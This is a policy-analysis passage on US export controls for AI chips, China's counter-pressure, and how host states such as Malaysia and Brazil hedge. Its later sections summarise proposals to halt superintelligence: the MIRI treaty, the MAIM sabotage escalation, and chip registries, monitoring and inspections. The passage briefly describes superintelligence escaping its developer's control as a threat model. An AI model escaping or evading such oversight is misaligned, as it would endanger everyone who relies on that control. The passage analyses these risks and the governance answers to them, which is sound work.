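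Silence in November does not mean the threat is empty. On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on its lists. China's Commerce Ministry called this "extremely malicious" and promised "necessary measures" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move*). Ten days later, China announced its broadest rare earth controls yet.

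### Rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, chip-making equipment, cars and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. The requirement applied to exports to every country, and within weeks car makers in Europe and Japan had stopped some production lines for lack of parts.

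The October 2025 rules went further and would have required a company outside China to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods to another foreign country if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. China would have reviewed applications case by case when the materials were for making advanced chips, or for AI research with potential military uses. These rules closely resemble the American foreign direct product rules, which undermines Beijing's objection to long-arm jurisdiction. Chinese officials could reply that they copied the method only after Washington had used it on them for years.

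The threat worked. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year and China suspended its October controls. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. American officials complain that the magnets arrive too slowly. The think tank CSIS estimates that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States are still about 75 per cent below their level before the controls, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

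China can therefore respond to the November 2026 rule without announcing anything, by processing licences more slowly. It could also act openly in late November 2026, when its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire.

Minerals give China strong leverage over Washington but are a clumsy tool for influencing hosts. A chip designer in California needs them, directly or through its suppliers, while a data-centre operator in Johor buys finished servers. China can hurt a host's manufacturers, as it hurt Japanese car makers, but that would punish a country it hopes to win over.

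### Warnings to third countries

Beijing has also warned governments directly. In April 2025, when dozens of countries were negotiating tariff reductions with Trump, the Commerce Ministry said that China would never accept a deal made at its expense and would retaliate against any country that signed one. After Malaysia agreed to the trade deal that could require it to match American restrictions, the ministry told Malaysian officials that it had "grave concerns" but named no penalty.

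A month after the first warning, the ministry responded to American guidance on Ascend chips. It said that any organisation or individual that carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. An Egyptian ministry could in theory break Chinese law by rejecting Huawei because of the guidance, and could break American law by accepting Huawei. China would find it hard to enforce its law in Cairo, but a company with a factory or customers in China has reason to take the law seriously.

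### South Korea and the THAAD missile-defence system

An older dispute shows more clearly what China does when a government ignores such warnings. In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The two allies said it was for defence against North Korea. China objected that the radar could see into its territory, and threatened "necessary measures" if the deployment went ahead.

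Most of the punishment fell on companies. Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, gave up a golf course for the site in early 2017, and Chinese inspectors closed most of its roughly 100 supermarkets in China, usually citing fire safety. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Chinese visits fell from about 8 million in 2016 to 4 million in 2017. Korean pop concerts and television dramas largely disappeared from China. Chinese officials did not admit to imposing sanctions, which made it hard for South Korea to challenge them under trade rules.

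China spared the goods it needed. South Korean exports to China, which included many memory chips, grew by about 14 per cent in 2017.

In October 2017 South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that the country had no plans to add more THAAD batteries, join an American missile-defence network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. The next day China and South Korea announced that relations would return to normal. The existing battery stayed, and Lotte sold its Chinese supermarkets the following year. In Schelling's terms, China failed to compel South Korea to remove the system but may have deterred it from accepting more. Even that is uncertain, because Seoul said the statement described its policy and a later government denied that it was a commitment.

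### Sweden and Huawei

The Swedish case is closer to AI infrastructure. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, from the country's new 5G networks, on the advice of the armed forces and the security service. The Chinese Foreign Ministry urged Sweden to correct what it called a mistake and avoid harm to Swedish companies in China.

Ericsson, Huawei's Swedish competitor, had the most to lose. Its chief executive lobbied the Swedish trade minister against the ban. In July 2021 Ericsson won about 2 per cent of a large 5G order led by the state-owned operator China Mobile, down from about 11 per cent in the previous round. Ericsson had just told investors to expect a much smaller share of the Chinese market because of Sweden's decision.

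Sweden kept its ban, which its courts upheld in 2021 and 2022, and Huawei began an international arbitration claim. Ericsson's worldwide sales stayed flat in 2021, as gains elsewhere offset its losses in China. The punishment may still have influenced other governments that were deciding whether to exclude Huawei, but this is hard to establish because they had several other reasons to hesitate.

Both countries were rich, had close ties to the United States and had serious security worries, so they may have been unusually willing to accept the losses. A poorer host could give in sooner, but China might also have less to punish there, because few countries have a company like Ericsson that depends on Chinese orders.

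### Whether the Chinese offer is free of conditions

Chinese leaders have long described their aid and investment as free of political strings. The claim is partly right if judged by what a host must promise before it signs. Nothing public about the Egyptian bid requires Cairo to refuse American companies or admit inspectors, whereas G42 had to accept compliance reviews and screen its customers. Kazakhstan did not have to give up Pax Silica to be a member of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

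The one political condition China applies almost everywhere is that its partners must not recognise Taiwan as a state. Most governments already comply, so they hardly notice it.

Loan contracts can also be a source of pressure. Anna Gelpern and colleagues, in *How China Lends* (2021), examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 poorer countries. Every contract from the China Development Bank treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default. About half of that bank's contracts also had broadly worded clauses that could be triggered by harm to the interests of a Chinese entity. A government that borrowed on those terms and later excluded Huawei might have to repay the loan early.

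The measures against South Korea and Sweden were also conditions in practice, although neither government had agreed to them. They are harder for a host to plan for than an American licence. G42's managers can read in their contract what Microsoft may do if they breach it, but Lotte had no way to look up how Beijing would respond if it gave up its golf course.

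## The host governments' case for dealing with both sides

Host governments have seen both powers punish countries that displeased them, and many conclude that they should not depend on either. Scholars of international relations call this strategy *hedging*, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers so that a quarrel with one would be bearable. A hedging government need not treat the two alike and may, for example, get most of its chips from one and most of its export earnings from the other.

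China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009, while the United States remains an important investor and source of technology. In *Entre Washington e Pequim*, Antonelli (2026) accepts that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries, and she calls the American security argument serious. But she objects that Brazil's decisions about its own infrastructure now depend on a foreign power's permission. She also cites a Brazilian study's warning that having to choose between Washington and Beijing could damage the country's industries.

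### What a host gains

Malaysia shows how much money is involved. It approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, which was 43.9 per cent of all investment approved in that period, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Foreign investment of all kinds came from both sides: in the first nine months of 2026, American investors contributed about RM60 billion, and Chinese and Singaporean investors about RM38 billion each, The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports. Turning away Chinese customers could also deter non-Chinese investors, since American companies build data centres in the region partly to meet Chinese demand.

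The argument from jobs is weaker, because a data centre needs many builders but few permanent staff. Malaysian ministers hope for more jobs at the companies that will use the computing. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's budget for 2027 sets a target of 200,000 workers with AI skills and gives the agency responsible nearly RM15 million, or about RM75 a worker, according to The Rakyat Post's *Budget 2027* (2026).

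Competition can also lower prices. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) describes steep discounts from Huawei during a worldwide memory shortage that could last until 2030. A host can benefit from those discounts without buying from Huawei, because an American seller that knows about them has a reason to improve its own offer.

A second supplier also protects a host if the first one cuts it off. Serpro, a state-owned company that runs part of the Brazilian federal government's computer systems, tested Huawei's Ascend chips in November 2025, partly to find out what it would cost to adapt its software. The results were favourable, and by early December 2026 Serpro was negotiating a first delivery, according to Veja's *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*. Serpro will keep buying from Nvidia and plans to test chips from two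 more makers. It says it began to diversify before the latest American restrictions, and the date of the tests supports this.

This kind of insurance is expensive. Programs written for Nvidia's chips usually need changes before they run on Ascend, so Serpro would have to maintain two versions of any program it wanted to protect and employ engineers who understand both.

### The CLOUD Act and control over data

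The US Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) in March 2018. Microsoft had argued that American prosecutors could not use a US warrant to obtain emails it kept on a server in Dublin. The act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, wherever it keeps the data. The provider can ask a court to cancel an order that would make it break foreign law, but the act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with Washington, such as Britain and Australia.

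Anwar has worried about the act, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Korean news agency Newspim. Others share his concern. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened so far.

Concern about the CLOUD Act is reasonable but narrower than it sounds. The Act covers criminal investigations, and a defence ministry has more to fear from the separate American law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. More importantly, both laws apply to whoever holds the data, and Nvidia does not hold the data of a ministry that buys its chips. Malaysia could avoid most of the problem by running Nvidia hardware in a data centre that a Malaysian company operates. The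 CLOUD Act is therefore a good reason to favour local ownership, but that does little to justify choosing Huawei.

The November 2026 rule makes local ownership harder because it exempts American-owned operators from the licence requirement. The quickest way for a host to get advanced computing is therefore to let an American company hold its data. Brazilian companies also object, on commercial grounds. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) reports that ABES, an association of about 2,000 software and technology companies, warned that the rule could create "unequal conditions of competition" with American subsidiaries and harm universities and research centres.

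### Malaysia from May 2025 to December 2026

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. A local company, Skyvast, was to build it with Huawei. BIS had published its warning about Ascend chips less than a week earlier. On 20 May her office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without explanation. On 21 May the trade ministry said the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project, according to Malay Mail's *Miti on Skyvast-Huawei project* (2025). The ministry promised full compliance with export-control laws, but it did not accept that Washington could choose Malaysia's suppliers, and it reaffirmed the country's "sovereign right to formulate its policies".

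In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country. Fulcrum describes this as the quickest response in the region, and notes that Washington was preparing its own licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand at the time. Malaysian officials may have hoped that the permit would make the American licence unnecessary, but if so, it only delayed the licence by sixteen months.

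Malaysia's permit covered only chips leaving the country. The government required no licence to import chips and did not make data centres disclose who used them. A Chinese company could therefore rent any number of chips in Malaysian data centres without involving the authorities.

Anwar's government set aside RM2 billion (about $490 million) in its 2026 budget for a *sovereign AI* cloud, meaning AI infrastructure under the government's own legal and practical control. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for the project. Trump's officials had named that chip in their warning the year before. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* adds that choosing Huawei would be the first known case of a foreign government officially preferring Chinese AI chips to American ones, and that one person familiar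 with the discussions called the decision "purely commercial".

That description is hard to accept for a system meant to hold military and intelligence data. American officials were alarmed that Malaysia might use Huawei equipment to process secrets that other governments had shared with it. Newspim also reports that the Malaysian government had picked state-controlled Telekom Malaysia, which already worked with Huawei on cloud services, as the main operator. Officials from Malaysia's National Security Council were due in Washington later that month, and the government was considering a different form of tender that would let Nvidia and other American companies compete more directly.

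The US Commerce Department released its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries on 16 November. Two days later Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, asked for clarification, particularly on whether the licences covered services that data centres provide to third parties. He said he would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially explained the requirement, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Without waiting for an answer, he told reporters in Shenzhen that data-centre operators "must comply with US rules and regulations" and that those not prepared to do so should not operate in Malaysia.

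On the same day, Anwar and Trump announced that their governments planned to cooperate on the sovereign cloud. Washington offered $50 million, about a tenth of the project's budget. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* quotes Malaysia's communications regulator as saying that the country would decide the design, procurement and operation. The infrastructure and data would remain under Malaysian law and in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control". The CLOUD Act uses almost exactly the same words, and Malaysia's lawyers presumably chose them for that reason, though this wording would not protect data that an American company held. American companies would have to bid under Malaysian procurement rules, and nothing in the announcement excludes Huawei, so Malaysia has not yet settled the choice of chips.

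On 24 November, within a day of Washington putting Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that data-centre operators would receive a notice advising them not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. The ministry said Malaysia would not "allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The notice seems to carry no penalty of its own, but an operator that ignored it would have trouble buying American chips.

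Malaysia continued its talks with Washington. In a 25 November interview, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and that he expected the two sides to find common ground, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. On 1 December Johari told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He urged operators to continue their projects, since the restrictions affected only the most advanced American chips.

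### What the restrictions could cost Malaysia

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. Much of this investment depends on Chinese demand. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with roughly 60 per cent of Malaysia's data centres. If Johor also has 60 per cent of the country's computing capacity, ByteDance alone would account for about 54 per cent of the national total.

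Amir gave a more reassuring account, describing the large cloud operators in Malaysia as generally Western and saying they mostly use the capacity themselves. He may be right about those operators, but his account leaves out landlords such as DayOne, which rent space to ByteDance. A source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 per cent of the company's bookings and used ordinary processors there, not AI chips. If that is true, the restrictions would affect less of the Chinese business than the estimates suggest.

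CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the country's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. That would be a minor slowdown for an economy that grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small beside the RM123.5 billion of approved investment, partly because approvals are only plans and partly because so much of the money goes on imported servers. Economists subtract imports when they calculate gross domestic product, so a cancelled Nvidia order reduces both investment and imports and barely changes the total.

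Still, CIMB's worst case may be too mild. Bankers told The Straits Times in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and that delays of up to six months were likely. A Shanghai-based former project manager thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never be built. Veja's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* describes a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Banks stopped work on the loan, and five institutions discussed withdrawing.

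A few companies could lose a great deal even if the economy as a whole does not. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, within days of the first reports about Megaspeed. Operators have also reserved far more electricity than they use. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly seventeen times the 1.4 gigawatts of existing capacity. Johari told Parliament in October that operators would have to pay for the power in their contracts whether or not they used it. Those that reserved electricity for Chinese customers could therefore still have to pay for it after losing those customers.

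### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

The other four countries that need licences have reacted more quietly. Singapore has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in more than 70 facilities. Hours after the rule's release, two of its ministries said they were studying it and talking to affected companies, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The rule threatens Singapore less because it already has strong export controls and a mature industry that depends less on new building. Thailand is more exposed to a fall in investment, and the Bangkok firm that American authorities flagged in May 2026 had ties to the country's national AI programme.

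The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia, according to Exame's *Nvidia suspende envio de servidores de IA a 4 países* (2026). Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to hold back servers bound for all four South-East Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. Customers with no Chinese connection presumably had to wait too.

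Brazil's government formed a task force under two ministers and stressed that the US rule requires authorisation for chip sales but does not ban them. The largest project in doubt is a complex for ByteDance in the north-eastern state of Ceará, with planned investment of more than 200 billion reais, including 108 billion for equipment by 2035. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the rule could also complicate the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer. Veja's *A guerra dos chips já começa a cobrar seu preço no Brasil* reports that Brazilian cloud companies fear shipments due after 21 December will not arrive until Washington grants new licences.

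| Country | Main exposure | Response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.6 GW of capacity, and Megaspeed's headquarters | Studying the rule, consulting companies, investigating Megaspeed |
| Thailand | Fast-growing investment, and an alleged diversion case | Apparently no formal public response |
| Indonesia | Rentals to Chinese developers, such as Moonshot's cancelled contract | Apparently no formal public response |
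| Brazil | The ByteDance complex, local cloud companies and a federal supercomputer | Ministerial task force, possible talks or challenge, negotiations for Ascend chips |

Exame gives two American reasons for including Brazil: the rapid growth of its data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business. Washington does not accuse the Brazilian government of deliberately diverting chips. So Brazil's ties with a Chinese supplier seem to have helped bring on the American pressure they are supposed to protect it from.

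### When rivalry gives a host bargaining power

A host's bargaining power depends on its alternatives. Suppose a ministry values an American computing system at $50 million and a Huawei system at $30 million. If only the Americans are selling, they can ask for almost $50 million, in money or political conditions, before the ministry refuses. If Huawei offers its system for $10 million, the ministry would gain $20 million by buying it. The American offer must then leave the ministry at least as well off, so the Americans can ask for at most $30 million. The ministry saves up to $20 million even if it never buys from Huawei.

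Malaysia's sovereign cloud fits this pattern. Ten weeks after the report that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei, Washington offered $50 million and accepted that Malaysia would keep control of the project. American officials may have had other reasons for the offer, and neither government has linked it to Huawei. But Malaysia got nothing comparable on commercial data centres, where the stakes were far larger. Washington had imposed the licence requirement two days before the offer, and Johari told operators to obey it.

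Huawei was a plausible supplier for a government cloud but could not replace the Nvidia chips that commercial operators had planned to install. Its chips still trail Nvidia's by a wide margin, and its newest line remains in limited production. In the example, a ministry that needs something only the Americans can supply has no $20 million alternative, so the Americans can again ask for nearly the full value. Brazil's government has considered negotiating over the rule or contesting it, but its members acknowledge that the United States controls the supply of these chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

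Threats can also destroy the advantage of having two competing offers. If Washington threatens to impose a $25 million cost on the ministry for buying from Huawei, the Chinese offer goes from a gain of $20 million to a loss of $5 million and stops being a useful alternative. If Beijing then threatens the same cost for buying American, the ministry also loses $5 million on the American deal at the $30 million price. The ministry would have been better off if neither power had taken an interest. A government considering Ascend chips faces a similar problem because both Washington and Beijing have issued legal warnings.

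When both sides threaten a government, delaying its decision is often sensible because it gives neither side a clear reason to punish it. Malaysia can put off choosing the chips for its sovereign cloud for a while, but a commercial operator with loans and electricity bills to pay cannot wait as easily.

Host governments could bargain better together. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to coordinate a response and put the case for the region's data centres to Washington. Coordination would make it harder to play one government off against another. But BIS judges each country separately, so each government has an incentive to seek better treatment for itself. Malaysia might well prefer faster licences for Johor to a regional position that also helps its competitors.

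### Whether neutrality shelters evasion

American critics can argue that dealing with both sides is profitable mainly because the host does not look closely at its customers. Malaysia's rules partly support this argument, since the country let the chips in without a licence and did not ask who was using them. On 10 November 2026 Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry was checking with customs whether any of Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

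Washington could impose import restrictions on hosts that tolerate evasion, and could also limit their access to other kinds of chips or downgrade their status in the American export-control system, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026).

The hosts have a good reply to part of the charge. Renting computing to a Chinese company is legal in Malaysia, and until recently BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. A company that rented computing to ByteDance was therefore not hiding anything. Smuggling is different, because exporters who declare Malaysia as the destination and send the servers elsewhere break Malaysia's own laws. Malaysia and Singapore both say they want to stop it.

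Both governments also complain that they lack information. Singaporean authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. This is in some tension with American accounts of a joint inspection that June, though an inspection can go well without the two sides sharing everything they know. Malaysia has similarly asked for a list of Nvidia's customers. Washington is better able than Kuala Lumpur to get sales records from an American company, and it can hardly expect Malaysian customs officers to trace chips if it will not name the buyers.

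The reply is less convincing about what Malaysia could have found out for itself. Malaysia would have had difficulty tracing a tenant's hidden owners, but it could have required importers to register their chips without much difficulty. Nvidia already asked its cloud partners for some information about their customers, and Malaysia could have demanded the same information before approving a data centre. It did not do so while investment was booming, perhaps because it feared that customers would go to Thailand or Indonesia.

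Singapore's example suggests that a host can have stricter controls and still do business with both powers, though even there Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A registry of importers would not require Malaysia to take a side either. It would let the government distinguish lawful Chinese tenants from smugglers, which it must do to defend those tenants in its talks with Washington.

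## The case for pressing hosts in order to prevent dangerous AI development

The November 2026 rule sorts a data centre's customers by nationality, but some AI safety researchers think governments should care about what a model could do, whoever owns it. They fear *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could escape its developer's control and cause human extinction. They therefore have the same concern about an American project in Abu Dhabi as about a Chinese one in Malaysia.

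If the leading countries agreed to limit dangerous AI development, a developer could move to a country outside the agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has tried to solve this problem in a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere.

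A developer can split its business across countries. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI also worries that researchers will emigrate, that a government inside the agreement will secretly send forbidden work abroad, and that companies outside it will undercut those that obey. Researchers can move far more easily than a hundred thousand chips can, so the countries that already have large data centres matter most, and a country without chips is of little use to developers even if its government welcomes them.

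The argument depends on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, which they think would be enough to justify a halt. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. A host government that thinks the danger is negligible will see the pressure only as foreigners telling it whom to do business with.

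### Threatening to disable a dangerous project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can restrain one another without a treaty. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) They expect that no major power would tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that foresaw this would not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

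They describe five steps of escalation:

1. Espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages or breaking into its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats to assets unrelated to AI.

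The list has no diplomatic step, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and want governments to improve their cyber weapons so that they can avoid such attacks. They say they are analysing threats that states can already make, not advocating attacks. That is partly fair, but they do recommend that governments prepare for sabotage, make their readiness known and agree not to fortify their data centres against it.

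If a Chinese company were training a dangerous model on rented servers in Johor, Washington could ask the Malaysian government to evict the company or cut off its electricity. It would not have that option if the servers were in China. If Malaysia refused, an attack on the servers would be less likely to start a war between nuclear powers than an attack on Chinese soil. That makes the threat of an attack more believable, but it puts Malaysia at risk.

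Carrying out the threat would also hurt largely the wrong people. A Malaysian landlord could lose a building, while the developer would lose only rented computing time and perhaps some weeks of training. If the developer had saved a copy of its weights elsewhere, it could carry on with other chips.

Alliances further complicate pressure on hosts. If Beijing thought that OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi was close to producing superintelligence, it would have to consider the American forces stationed in the Emirates before attacking. A developer planning something dangerous might therefore look for a host with a powerful protector. Hosts without one would run the greatest risk of attack, even if their data centres were used only for ordinary work.

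### A treaty that reaches non-members

MIRI's draft agreement would start with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies starting with these two countries by citing their substantial lead in AI. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that the two rivals should unite against a shared threat, as warring factions sometimes do. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is currently worried enough to sign.

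Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also have to keep any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth, in a monitored facility. At full speed, an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 would take 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the limit.

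The American export controls allow far more than the treaty does. Even at half their theoretical speed, the 757 H100s that fit under the November 2026 rule's threshold could complete a run banned by the treaty in about a month. A host could therefore comply with current American rules and still house banned runs.

Under the draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would stop selling such chips to non-members and would promise to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop dangerous projects in those countries. MIRI expects non-members' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. In return for joining, countries could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work. Poorer members would also get technical help, and richer members would pay part of their costs.

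MIRI observes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. The treaty would drastically change Malaysia's position. Malaysia can bargain now because Washington and Beijing want different things from it. Under the treaty, both would make the same demand, and Malaysia would have nowhere else to buy.

The draft and MIRI's explanation of it suggest roughly this order of escalation:

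1. Diplomacy and the benefits of membership.
2. Questions and inspections. A member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for an inspection.
3. Trade restrictions, economic sanctions, restrictions on assets and visa bans.
4. An appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. Cyber operations to sabotage the project.
6. Seizure of the chips.
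7. Military action to disable or destroy the hardware or the site.

In an emergency, members could skip steps. Before using sabotage or force, a government would need credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, as soon as security allowed. It could not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext to change the host's government.

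A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters or permanently disabling them. It would remain a possible target if it then pursued superintelligence. Kazakhstan could join two coalitions and wait to see whether anyone expelled it, but under this treaty a country could not escape the rules by staying out or leaving.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Others want countries such as Canada, Germany and Australia to start building international AI safety frameworks without either superpower. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that this work falls to middle powers because Washington and Beijing have chosen national advantage over cooperation on safety. One plan for a coalition of middle powers would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per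 cent of its population. The European Union and India would together just about meet both conditions.

Members would limit their trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders from the start. If an outsider crossed agreed limits, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence. They would all act at the same time so that the target could not easily single out one member for retaliation.

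The coalition's strength would depend on who joined. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are among the three main suppliers of the memory those chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea joined, the coalition could stop many new data centres, wherever they were, from getting chips. Otherwise, its main option would be refusing to buy AI services.

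Washington could offer coalition members separate deals to leave, or threaten them with tariffs. Supporters of the plan acknowledge this danger and have suggested heavy penalties for members that defect. These penalties might hold the coalition together but would also give hesitant governments a reason not to join.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues instead that these countries need enough computing capacity, choice and bargaining power to avoid subordination to either superpower. A host that followed this advice would want more chips at home and the freedom to use them. A coalition against superintelligence could let it have the chips but would have to supervise their use.

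### Registries, monitoring equipment and evaluation centres

All these proposals require ways to tell a dangerous training run from ordinary business. A data center used to answer customers' questions may look the same from a satellite as one used to train a new model. Governments would need several kinds of equipment and institutions to tell the two apart, some of which would have to be in host states.

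A *chip registry* records who owns each advanced chip, where it is and when it moves. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building one through export licences, with sellers identifying the chips and the buyer. Inspectors could detect diversion by comparing the registry with the chips they found on site, and tamper-evident cameras could confirm between visits that the chips had not moved.

Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to travel between them and several known landmarks. This is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China but perhaps not Johor from neighbouring Singapore. The method can't show what the chips are doing. To check that, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers can build reliable monitoring into the hardware.

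Evaluation centres would test whether new models had dangerous abilities. Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's technical staff would run the tests at their own sites or in monitored data centres. Other governments might see a summary of the results but would not get the model unless its owner agreed.

A host could gain a good deal from accepting such arrangements. Under the treaty, it could keep a large data centre only if it accepted supervision. Even without a treaty, a rival would have less reason to sabotage a data centre if the host government could show that the building served only ordinary customers. An evaluation centre would bring skilled jobs and some influence over the rules. With a chip registry, Malaysia's trade minister would not have had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips.

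A host's main reason to refuse inspectors is to protect its secrets. MIRI's draft would require the technical body to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so the host would be admitting inspectors who reported to the two governments whose spying it most feared. An evaluation centre would also attract thieves, because it would hold some of the most valuable model weights in the world.

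The great powers could press a host either to accept oversight or to resist it. Washington has an interest in a Malaysian chip registry that American officials can read, since it would help them enforce export controls. Beijing might oppose that registry for the same reason, or demand equal access. If inspectors wanted to examine an American developer's site in the Emirates, Washington could urge the host to keep Chinese inspectors out. A shared institution would be more useful for safety than one controlled by a single power, but each power has reason to prefer an institution that monitors only its rival.

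### Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Physical attacks on data centres in host states have already happened, though not because of dangerous AI. At the start of March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader. Amazon Web Services confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, a Reuters report published by Zawya, this was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

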